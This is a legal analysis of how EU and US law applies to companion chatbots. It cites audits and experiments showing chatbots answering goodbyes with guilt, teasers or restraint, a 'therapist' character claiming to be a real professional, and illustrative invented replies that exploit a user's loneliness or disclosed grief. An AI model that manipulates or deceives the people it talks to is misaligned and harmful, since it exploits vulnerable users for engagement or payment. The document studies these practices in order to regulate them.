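# Exploiting psychological vulnerability: how the law judges companion chatbots

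## Companion chatbots and the laws that may apply to them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies design and market their products for this purpose. Replika, run by the San Francisco company Luka, lets a user create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and Character.AI offers many characters to talk to. Other products become companions through use. For example, someone who first used ChatGPT to draft an email might later talk to it about a divorce. All these products run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and build a reply by predicting what is likely to come next.

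Some people who use companion chatbots are lonely, young or ill, and a product they talk to every night is well placed to influence them. Several laws in Europe and the United States forbid companies to exploit such vulnerabilities, and others make companies liable when their products injure someone. Legislators wrote most of these laws with other products in mind. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the EU has no law specific to AI companions, though several general ones may apply.

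### The features that matter legally

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, worked with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris on a 2026 study of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. The study lists memory, mirroring of the user's feelings, human-like design and constant availability as the distinguishing features of a companion chatbot. A lawyer would add the way the company makes money to that list.

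A chatbot with memory stores facts about the user, such as a birthday, a routine or an old joke, and brings them up later. This makes the user feel known. It also means the company's system holds a record of the user's weak points, which may matter when a court considers what the company could have foreseen.

Mirroring is when a chatbot's replies match the user's mood. It is closely related to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with people even when this makes their replies less accurate. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), traces sycophancy to training methods that favour empathetic, engaging language.

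It is hard to judge whether a chatbot's human-like persona (a name, a face, a voice, even a typing rhythm) is deceptive. There is no person behind it, but Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) point out in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that human-likeness is part of what customers want, and that much of it comes from fluent language even where no designer intended it. They also cite research in which users report less loneliness. A complaint that the chatbot seemed human will therefore rarely be enough, and a claimant will need to point to something more specific that it did.

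Constant availability is simple enough: the chatbot answers at any hour, and some products also start conversations themselves through notifications on the user's phone.

Companies earn revenue from subscriptions or from the time people spend in the app, and either way their income can rise as users become more attached. For example, according to the *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, Luka proposed in June 2023 to offer Italians a free version of Replika and a paid version with romantic content. Selling romance by subscription is not unlawful in itself, but it gives the company a financial interest in how attached its users become.

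General assistants such as ChatGPT share most of these features, and JCOTS concluded that it makes little sense for policy to separate "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for company. The figures it collected support this. In a 2025 British survey, 79% of the teenagers had used an AI companion, and they preferred ChatGPT. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a product sold for companionship.

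The companion label is still some indication of risk. JCOTS also describes an exercise in which researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion products 22.2% of the time. But the general laws apply based on what a product does and the effects it has, whatever the company calls it. Only the statutes written for companion chatbots depend on a definition, and drafters disagree on what it should cover. Virginia considered two bills in 2026. One covered systems that simulate a sustained human relationship, while the other covered almost any open-ended chatbot from a large operator.

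### How many people use them

Survey results vary widely, mostly because the questions differ. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. JCOTS gives 14% for the two together, which appears to be a simple sum and would double-count anyone who uses them for both. Among adults under 30, one in five uses a chatbot for emotional support.

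Surveys that ask broader questions report higher numbers. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* says that 27% of adult internet users in the US have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The survey itself, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), found that 31% of that group consider their chatbot a friend, or roughly 8% of adult internet users. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of US adults have tried a companion app and 8% call themselves frequent users.

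The same thing happens with teenagers. In Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 64% use chatbots, 16% have used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), however, reports that 72% had used an "AI companion" at least once. Pew's figures are safer to cite for emotional use because Pew asked about it directly.

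Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) includes younger children, covering ages 9 to 17. Of the children who use AI, 37% have discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The share is 45% among those who feel lonely at least some of the time and 31% among those who hardly ever do. Among daily users, 42% said a month without AI would be hard. The survey cannot show whether AI use makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI, so a claimant should not cite it as proof of either. In Europe, nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 who were polled had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*.

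BEUC cites company figures of about 40 million total users worldwide for Replika and about 20 million monthly users for Character.AI, but it found no public count of EU users for either.

### Comfort and exploitation

Suppose a woman tells her companion app, late on her birthday, that nobody called. Her subscription ends the next day. The app might reply: "I'm sorry, that hurts. Is there someone you'd like to call tomorrow?" Or it might say: "I remembered, and I'm the only one who did. If you let your plan end tomorrow, you'll have nobody."

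One reply comforts her in her loneliness and points her towards other people, while the other presents her loneliness as a reason to keep paying. The model generates its replies, so no employee need have written either one. But the company chose how to train the model, what to store about her, and whether to check for manipulative replies.

In legal terms, her loneliness is a vulnerability, a condition or circumstance that makes a person easier to influence or harm. Exploitation means using a vulnerability in a way that harms the person or someone else, whether or not anyone planned it. Each law covers different vulnerabilities, and some cover only those on a fixed list. A fixed list is poorly suited to companion chatbots because, as Teo and colleagues argue, a vulnerability can emerge through the conversations themselves. The woman may have been well when she signed up and come to depend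 on the app since.

Most real cases will be less clear than the birthday example. JCOTS counts saying "I'll miss you" to a user who is logging off among the design features that make it hard to leave. A friend might say the same thing and mean no harm. Testing is needed to tell whether such a message is a passing pleasantry or part of a pattern.

### Four families of law

Four kinds of law may apply to the reply about the subscription. They differ in who can take action under them and whether someone must already have been harmed.

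| Family of law | Who enforces it | Must harm have happened? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition**: Article 5 of the EU AI Act | National market surveillance authorities | No. Significant harm must have occurred or be reasonably likely | Orders to change or withdraw the system; fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **Consumer protection**: the EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive; in the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act and state laws | EU: national authorities and courts. US: the FTC and state attorneys general. Consumers can sue under the EU rules and many state laws | EU: no, a likely effect on a consumer's decision is enough. US: an unfair practice must cause substantial injury or be likely to | Orders to stop; fines or civil penalties; in some cases refunds or compensation |
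| **Product liability and negligence**: US state law; the EU Product Liability Directive and national law | The injured person, or the family after a death, in court | Yes | Compensation; in some US cases punitive damages as well |
| **Companion-specific statutes**: California's SB 243, New York's companion law and others | Mostly state attorneys general; in California injured users can also sue | Usually not for a public authority; yes for a private suit in California | Civil penalties and orders; damages in private suits |

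Laws specific to companion chatbots are the newest family, and their number is growing fast. JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 US states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Most require the operator to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Congress had passed no chatbot statute by then, although the House had passed one bill, the KIDS Act.

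### Regulators, claimants and fault

In a regulator's case, a public authority enforces the law on behalf of everyone. It can usually demand internal documents and often need not identify a particular victim. If it wins, the result is typically an order, a fine or both. The FTC used its information powers in September 2025 to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. The FTC was conducting an inquiry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued the maker of Character.AI, alleging that it uses addictive design to hook minors.

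The person harmed brings a private claim and receives any compensation. They have to prove the harm and its connection to the product, usually with far less access to the company's records at the start. Many such claims end without a ruling. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits in January 2026, but a settlement does not establish that the company was liable. The same conduct can lead to both a private claim and a case brought by the state, and a fine paid to the state does not by itself compensate the user.

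Private claims also differ in whether the claimant must show that the company was at fault. If an app sends messages all night to a teenager who has stopped sleeping, the family could sue in negligence, a fault-based claim. They would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care because a sensible developer would have expected this kind of harm and, for example, switched off the messages at night. Under strict liability, the family need not prove carelessness but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A company can therefore lose even if it tried hard to be careful.

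Even under strict liability, the claimant must prove defect, damage and causation, and causation may be the hardest of these to prove when the harm is psychological. Strict liability can also resemble negligence in practice. When the complaint is about a product's design, many American courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer alternative was available, which is close to judging whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

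### Data protection and the Replika decision

Data protection law can also apply to companion chatbots, in addition to the four families. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation governs what companies may do with personal data, and people tell companion chatbots a great deal about themselves. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of Replika's users in Italy. It conditionally suspended the order in June, then ruled against the company on 10 April 2025. The Garante's *AI* press release of 19 May 2025 announced a fine of €5 million.

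The Garante found that, as of February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data, had an incomplete privacy policy available only in English, and did not check users' ages, although it said the service was for adults. Some gaps remained in 2025. For example, a child who had signed up with a false birth date could later enter the real one and keep the account. The authority dropped a charge about children's consent, reasoning that Luka did not offer the service to children.

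The Garante did not decide whether Replika manipulates its users or exploits lonely adults, because the charges concerned data. It cited sexually explicit replies and press reports of self-harm to show how serious the missing age checks were, but did not find that the chatbot had caused anyone injury. It also left open whether Luka's legal bases for running the chatbot and developing its model were valid, and began a separate inquiry.

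Even the findings the Garante did make may not be final, because an appeal is pending, according to a note on the published decision. The Garante has already lost one comparable case. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026) reports that a Rome court annulled the regulator's fine against OpenAI in March 2026, almost entirely on a point of procedure.

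## Establishing what the chatbot does to its users

A court or regulator needs a description of a practice: what the chatbot sends, to whom, when and how often. It cannot do much with the claim that an app "is manipulative". Both sides can check a description such as "In 62 of 200 test conversations, Replika answered a goodbye with guilt, a teaser or some other tactic for keeping the user in the chat".

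De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp report that figure in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper that combines an audit of six apps with three experiments on users.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older general chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. In the longest conversations, the rate passed 50%. A goodbye lets the company's system detect that the user is about to leave while it can still reply.

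To see how apps use the moment when a user says goodbye, the researchers held 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the user's side. It sent four casual messages, then a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", but no real users were saying goodbye in these conversations.

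PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply in 59% of conversations, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

The two coders agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied their definitions consistently, but an outsider might still reject the definitions. One tactic, "emotional pressure to respond", consists of pressing the user with questions, and friends also ask questions when someone is leaving. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also talked to a random selection of popular characters. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, so its figure may partly reflect what those users wrote. Anyone who cites these percentages against a company should read the replies they are based on.

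*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like chatbots, treats the result for Flourish as evidence that manipulation is a design choice. The result helps a claimant who must point to a safer alternative, because it shows that a company can run a companion app without these replies, but it does not show that the other five companies chose them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or an unplanned side effect, and whether the designers know about them.

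### Whether the replies keep people in the chat

In the first experiment, 1,161 paid online participants, counted after exclusions, talked for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4 for the study. Each participant then said goodbye and was randomly assigned either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. Because of the random assignment, differences in how long the groups stayed can be attributed to the replies.

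The table sets these results beside the audit and a later experiment on whether people would stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
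| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

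The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than the neutral farewell did. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that engagement rose up to 14-fold. That is correct for the number of messages, but the baseline was very low. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the time users spent on the app. This is a small effect for one evening, and the experiment cannot show what happens when a user gets such replies every night for a year.

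The researchers also asked participants how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the teaser. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they typed a retort and left. Enjoyment explained none of the effect, which matters because a company may well argue that longer use shows satisfied customers. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it (one told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough").

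Guilt did not explain the effect either, but people have little to feel guilty about after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. Users with a long attachment might react differently. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to mirror the US population, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The tactic therefore does not need an existing bond, but the experiment did not test whether a bond of several months would strengthen it.

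In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated it. Restraint and emotional neglect made them much more likely to say they would quit or warn others, or to think the company deserved to be sued. The teaser had none of these effects, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. On this evidence, the tactic that keeps people longest also does the company the least harm. These reactions are hypothetical, however, since nobody cancelled a real subscription.

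Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive a manipulative intent. The teaser therefore works best on users who do not notice the manipulation, and they are unlikely to complain about it. A regulator that waits for complaints may mostly hear about cruder tactics.

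### Evaluations of whole apps

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined everything a new user sees, from sign-up to cancellation. They chose the five apps with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let the user customise the character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 they ran each app on a wiped phone and followed a script. They signed up, explored the free version, bought a subscription, used the paid features and cancelled. They also left each app unused for 4 and for 25 hours and recorded what it sent them. Two researchers independently annotated everything recorded after sign-up.

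They counted 276 dark patterns, meaning interface features that steer or mislead users to benefit the company at their expense, whether or not a designer intended it. Of these, 87 involved missing, unclear or false information, and 100 involved how the app presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The other 89 fitted neither group.

Many of these patterns could appear just as easily in a shopping app, but the ones that depend on the simulated relationship are more relevant here. Linky, Paradot and Replika give the relationship a level, and reaching a higher one unlocks features such as more "intimacy". Replika shows the user's companion in the background of the subscription screen. Paradot notifies users that the character is forming memories, and prompts them to upgrade when they tap to see those memories. Linky sends dozens of notifications a day, most of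 them suggestive, and the user has to change at least four settings to stop them.

The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply began "Wait, please don't go!" Replika asked what was making the user want to cancel "our chats", and Linky asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's character made a slightly guilt-inducing remark and walked away. Paradot sent a picture of a blank face. With only one message per app, the test shows that such replies occur but not how often.

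Replika had the most dark patterns (63) and Nomi the fewest (50), but these totals also don't rank the apps, because annotators have more to count in an app with more screens. When the annotators disagreed, it was often about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation, and lawyers will disagree about that too.

*AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief by the same AI Accountability Lab team, goes further and argues that using known manipulative designs is enough to indicate the designer's intent. The count of dark patterns cannot support that claim, because the researchers defined a dark pattern without reference to intent.

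### Tests with vulnerable users

The farewell audit used small talk, and the walk-through used a standard new customer. The tests that BEUC published come closer to the legal problem because the testers posed as three people with particular vulnerabilities. "Mark", who wanted something like a girlfriend, used Replika. "Maya", who needed advice about her mental health and a violent relationship, talked to a "therapist" character on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI. The sessions took place in December 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about 30 minutes each. The testers had no script, but across the three apps they brought up romance, violence, suicide, health and money.

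Replika started flirting with Mark while set to "friend", and proposed dates and places to meet. When he said that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings. But at the first sign of suicidal thoughts, it became distant and gave him helplines. The therapist character sometimes claimed to be a real professional and sometimes denied it, while a permanent notice below the text box said that it was an AI. The character assured Maya that it would keep her secrets, and did not respond more urgently when she described danger to a child. My AI refused romance and referred Anna to trusted adults and crisis services, but it sometimes ended a conversation abruptly while she was in distress.

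BEUC also reports that Replika's prompts to subscribe increased at moments of high emotional or sexual engagement, and concludes that the app uses intimacy to make money. But sexual content, selfies and voice messages are paid features, so the prompts may instead appear whenever a conversation reaches one of them. A tester could check this by holding an equally emotional conversation that doesn't involve any paid features.

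The comparison between apps is weak because each persona used only one app. My AI may have refused romance because Anna was a minor, and might have treated Mark differently. To separate the effect of the app from the effect of the user, testers would have to run every persona on every app several times. BEUC itself warns that results may vary with the version and language, and that the same message can get different replies.

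### Kinds of evidence and how they mislead

Anyone can open a test account, and users can hand over their own chats. The company holds the rest of the evidence, and an investigator will usually need a regulator's powers or a court's disclosure order to get it.

**Test accounts** show what a product does under known conditions, and the other side can repeat the test. But the script can influence the result. In the farewell audit, the researchers told GPT-4o to ask follow-up questions that would encourage engaging replies, then made it leave after four exchanges, so a real person might also have said "You're leaving already?" A tester can check whether an app exploits a vulnerability such as loneliness by running the same script on two accounts, with only one user mentioning being lonely. If that user gets clearly more pressure over many runs, the disclosure is probably the reason. None of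 the three projects made this comparison, so they are much better evidence of pressure on users in general than of the exploitation of a particular vulnerability.

Test results also go out of date. According to the AI Accountability Lab, Replika's terms stated in 2023 that the company hosted and trained its own models, but by March 2026 they referred to models from other providers. A test today may therefore be weak evidence of how the app behaved when a claimant used it two years ago. Investigators should record the date, app version and account settings, and should ask the company early to preserve old models and instructions.

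**Chat logs** show what a real user experienced, sometimes over months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. When one participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. While another was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with him.

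Most participants who shared chats chose the excerpts themselves, and a selection can mislead in either direction. When one woman said she feared dying alone, her companion replied "you have me", which looks bad in isolation. But when she later said she wanted to go out and meet people, it told her that this might be good for her. The log may also omit where a character came from. Another participant recalled that her companion had threatened to kill itself if she left, but a user had created that character and modelled it on a mentally ill figure from a book. An investigator should ask for the complete chat history and the character's description and settings.

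**Retention experiments** are tests in which a company gives some users a new version of a feature and compares how long they stay or how many renew. They can provide the best evidence of an effect on real customers, but much depends on what the company measured. If it counted messages, the angry retorts in the farewell study would count as engagement. An average can also hide serious effects on a small group, so an investigator should ask for separate results for minors and the heaviest users.

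**Training objectives** show what the developers rewarded the model for. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. Such an objective makes manipulative replies more likely, but does not prove what caused any given reply, and Knox and colleagues present their causal links as hypotheses. A harmless-looking objective is only weak evidence in the company's favour, since models can also learn manipulation from users' approval. A company that rents its model from another provider may not have the training records.

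**Internal messages** and policies show what people at the company knew and allowed. According to Knox and colleagues, Meta's internal chatbot rules explicitly permitted "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Such a rule is strong evidence of what the company would accept, but the investigator still needs logs or tests to show how often these interactions happened. One employee's worried email may not reflect what the company believed, and a lack of such messages may mean either that nothing was wrong or that nobody checked.

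### A checklist for sorting replies

Suppose a man has told his companion app that his wife, Karen, left him without explaining why. A week later he types that he is going to bed. The app might answer in any of these ways:

| Type of reply | What to check | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Does the reply accept his decision and ask for nothing? | "Sleep well. I hope the interview goes smoothly tomorrow." |
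| Persuasion | Does it ask for something openly, with true reasons and an easy way to refuse? | "Before you go: the paid plan adds voice calls for €8 a month. It's fine to say no." |
| Pressure to stay | Does it make leaving feel costly, through guilt, alarm or something held back? | "Already? There was something I'd finally got up the courage to tell you." |
| Use of a disclosed weakness | Does the pressure rely on something painful that he has told the app? | "So you just walk out with no explanation, like Karen did. Stay until I feel better." |

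A friendly tone does not show which type a reply belongs to. The teaser about courage is polite, and so was the most effective reply in the farewell study. The use of memory does not show it either, because the app also remembered the interview. A reader can tell the last two types apart by removing the personal detail and rereading the line. Without the reference to Karen, the final example is an ordinary guilt trip. Mentioning her uses his disclosure against him.

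One such reply proves only that the app can produce it. To establish a practice, the investigator should send the same goodbye from many new accounts, each given the same chat history, and report how many replies were of each type, including the harmless ones.

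## Testing a chatbot against the EU AI Act's prohibitions

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. Two of the bans could apply to a companion chatbot. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Both bans apply only if the system also changes people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They have applied since 2 February 2025.

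The Act does not define "manipulative techniques", "vulnerabilities" or "significant harm". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains these terms in the most detail. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Paul, Weiss expects authorities and courts to find them persuasive, according to its *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

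The Commission first published the guidelines on 4 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, they have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025. The paragraph numbers in this section follow the February text, and a lawyer citing them should first check them against the July version.

### The conditions

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) | Paragraphs of the guidelines |
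|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same | 60–62, 98–100 |
| **What the system does** | Uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | 63–75, 101–112 |
| **Behaviour** | The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | 76–84, 113 |
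| **Harm** | Significant harm to the person, someone else or a group, suffered or reasonably likely | Significant harm to the person or someone else, suffered or reasonably likely | 85–93, 114–120 |
| **Causal link** | A plausible link from the technique to the behaviour to the harm | A plausible link from the exploitation to the behaviour to the harm | 61, 94–96, 99 |

An authority must establish every condition of the ban it relies on. The Commission lists four conditions and discusses causation alongside them. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum treats causation as a fifth condition in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

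The conduct condition will rarely be in dispute. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that a company can place a system on the market without charging for it, so a free companion app counts. "Use" covers any moment after launch, so a company can't defend an app that became manipulative after an update by showing that it was harmless at first. The bans apply to providers, which develop systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them professionally.

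### Manipulative and deceptive techniques

Subliminal techniques work without a person's awareness, for example through images that flash too quickly to notice. Users can read everything a chatbot writes, so this part of the ban will seldom matter for companion apps. One possible exception is what the Commission calls "temporal manipulation", where a system alters a user's sense of time and causes impatience and dependence.

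Purposefully manipulative techniques are more relevant. The Commission describes them as techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. They typically use cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. One example it gives is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. The invented reply that used Karen's departure to keep a man in the chat fits this description well.

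Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the ban also protects people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist it. A company therefore can't escape the ban simply because its app's guilt trips are obvious. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people often resented the pressure but still wrote back.

A technique is deceptive if it presents false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. An obvious candidate is the "therapist" character on Character.AI, which sometimes told BEUC's tester it was a real professional. The company could point to the permanent AI notice on the screen. The Commission accepts that visible labels reduce the risk of deception, but adds in a footnote that the ban may still apply if people are deceived despite the notice and the other conditions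 are met. Labels are also now a legal minimum. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that Article 50 of the Act has required certain AI systems to disclose that users are interacting with AI since 2 August 2026.

The company might also argue that the false claim was a hallucination, an unintended factual error by the language model. The Commission says that such errors may fall outside the ban, in particular if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health. This argument is weak for a character that presents itself as a therapist.

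### Manipulation that nobody planned

The Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly, saying in paragraph 69 that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A model may learn to manipulate from training data that contains many examples of manipulation. It may also learn this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people rate highly, if manipulative replies get good ratings.

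Article 3(1) of the Act gives this reading some support, because it recognises that a system may have implicit objectives that nobody programmed into it. A company could still argue that the Commission's reading gives the word "purposefully" no effect, and the Court of Justice would have to settle the point.

The Commission also says that a system does not count as using manipulative techniques if its manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Both conditions must be met, so the exception does not cover a company that ignored an obvious danger or one whose chatbot frequently manipulates users.

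The Commission does not say how rare the behaviour must be. In the farewell audit, PolyBuzz answered 59% of goodbyes with a manipulative reply, which would be hard to call incidental. Chai did so 13.5% of the time. Its maker might argue that any model trained on human conversation will sometimes sound clingy. An authority would then want to know whether the company had tested for such replies and what it did once it learned of them. A company that read the audit in 2025 and changed nothing would struggle to rely on the exception.

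### Objective or effect

An authority can prove that distorting behaviour was either the objective or the effect. The Commission says the objective can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. The objective is separate from the system's "intended purpose", the use the company describes in its instructions and advertising, because a company that plans to manipulate its users is unlikely to disclose that plan there. One example in the guidelines is a chatbot designed to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements so that they make seriously harmful financial decisions.

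A chatbot can be banned for its effect even if its provider meant no harm. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot, built to encourage healthy habits, that pushes some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no appropriate precautions.

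There must be enough evidence that the effect is likely, even if it has not happened yet, based on the circumstances, scientific knowledge and how the system is known to affect people in real life. Published experiments on manipulative replies would be relevant, and so would a company's own tests of which messages keep customers.

The change in behaviour must also be more than minor. Article 5(1)(a) requires a substantial reduction in the person's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. The most effective reply in the farewell experiment kept people in the chat for 82 extra seconds, which on its own is almost certainly too little. An authority would do better to focus on a more serious decision, such as renewing a subscription the user can't afford, stopping a medicine or breaking off contact with a friend.

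The Commission's definition of an informed decision helps the authority because it includes understanding the "possible effects of the AI system" on one's own behaviour. Someone who knows that a companion is software may not realise that its replies make it harder to leave.

Authorities normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, a test the Commission takes from EU consumer law. The Commission also allows them to consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This individual assessment suits companion chatbots, because an app that remembers one user's divorce and another's illness may pressure each of them differently.

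### Why Article 5(1)(b) does not require an impaired ability to decide

Article 5(1)(b) does not mention impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains in paragraph 113 that the listed vulnerabilities already reduce this ability, so children and others in these groups cannot protect themselves as other adults might.

Suppose a 14-year-old keeps talking to a companion chatbot until three in the morning because it says it will be sad if she leaves. If she knows that she needs to sleep and that the chatbot is a program, the company could argue under Article 5(1)(a) that she was still able to make an informed decision. The authority can avoid that argument by relying on Article 5(1)(b), which requires it to show that the app exploited a vulnerability due to her age, that this substantially changed what she did, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably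 likely.

### Which vulnerabilities count

The Commission understands "vulnerabilities" broadly, as cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibilities, but a person's vulnerability must be "due to" one of three things.

**Age** covers children under 18 and older people. The Commission says children are particularly likely to form attachments to AI systems. It describes older people as vulnerable when they have reduced cognitive capacities or struggle with complex technology, so a mentally sharp 70-year-old engineer would not automatically qualify as vulnerable.

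**Disability** covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder a person's full participation in society. Long-lasting depression could meet this definition, but a month of low mood probably could not. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

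**A specific social or economic situation** means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. Recital 29 mentions ethnic or religious minorities and people living in extreme poverty. The Commission adds that temporary circumstances may count, including unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status.

The Commission says that exploiting a vulnerability means objectively making use of it in a way that harms the person or others. This suggests that an app can exploit a child's vulnerability even if no one at the company knew the user was a child. Knowledge can still matter in borderline cases. The Commission says that a system that disadvantages poorer people because of biased training data is not automatically exploiting them. It should count as exploitation, however, if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant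 harm, and does not correct it. An authority might apply similar reasoning to a companion chatbot company that learns from its own data that it has many underage users.

### The loneliness gap

Loneliness is probably the vulnerability people most associate with companion chatbots, but in paragraph 109 the Commission excludes it from Article 5(1)(b). It reasons that anyone may experience loneliness or a grievance, so these are not "specific from a socio-economic perspective".

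This reasoning is open to challenge. The Act refers to a specific "social *or* economic situation", and living without friends or family is a social situation in the ordinary sense. Loneliness cannot be excluded for being common or temporary, since the Commission includes temporary unemployment, which is both. In the Commission's favour, the examples in recital 29 are all recognisably disadvantaged groups in society, and a ban with very large fines should have clear limits. The Commission's reading is the safer one to plan around until the Court of Justice rules otherwise.

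The Commission says that Article 5(1)(a) may cover the exploitation of loneliness. An authority relying on that provision must prove that the app used a manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impaired the user's ability to decide. Loneliness still matters because it helps explain why the technique worked.

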